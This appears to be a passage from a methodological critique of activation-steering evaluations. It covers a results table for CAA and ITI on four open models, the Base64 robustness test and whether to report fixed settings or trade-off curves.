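| Model and method | Target probability | Gain | Utility change, points | Lowest share kept |
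|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CAA | 0.77 | 0.12 | +1.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, ITI | 0.77 | 0.12 | −11.25 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B, CAA | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.50 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B, ITI | 0.75 | 0.08 | −6.00 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CAA | 0.66 | 0.04 | −1.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.03 | −7.25 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 7B, CAA | 0.58 | 0.16 | +0.25 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B, ITI | 0.64 | 0.22 | −5.25 | 0.72 |

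All eight combinations failed the control test. The four with ITI also failed the utility test, while the four with CAA passed it. Only Gemma with CAA passed the robustness test.

The robustness test can favour weak steering. Base64 reduced the target probability to between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight combinations, which is about chance for two options. This was a large fall for Llama 2 7B, which started at 0.77. Gemma with CAA started at only 0.58, so it kept 83% of its original value when it fell to 0.48. Any method that starts below 0.625 can fall to 0.5 and still pass.

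The Base64 result may also be weak evidence about steering, because the models may not have been able to read the encoded questions. Ding and colleagues' tables of results under these changes don't include the unsteered models, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

The control test may depend partly on chance. The refusal accuracies are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that there were only 50 questions. If so, a required gain of 5 points amounts to three more target answers. (For Llama 2 7B, the full results give identical figures for hallucination and corrigibility with every method, so one set is probably a copying error. This doesn't affect the refusal verdicts.)

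### A fixed point or a curve

Testing one fixed setting shows what users would get if they installed it and left it unchanged, and whether it passes every test. A trade-off curve can make a method look more dependable than it is if readers pick one strength for its control and another for its accuracy. If the experimenter measures the curve on the test questions and then reports its best point, the winner's curse again tends to inflate the result.

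A curve can show whether a failed setting was too strong. ITI lost 5 to 11 points of utility at strengths chosen only for control. A weaker setting might have kept most of the gain and stayed within the 2-point limit, but the fixed-point results can't show that. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that testing a single point doesn't capture the full trade-off. A curve also shows by how much a method missed a threshold.

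Raj's protocol combines the two approaches by comparing several strengths on selection data and then testing one on new data. However, it fixes the layer before using any benchmark, so another layer might give a similar behavioural gain with a smaller loss. Measuring neighbouring strengths on the held-out questions, once the choice is final, would also show how quickly losses grow around the chosen setting.
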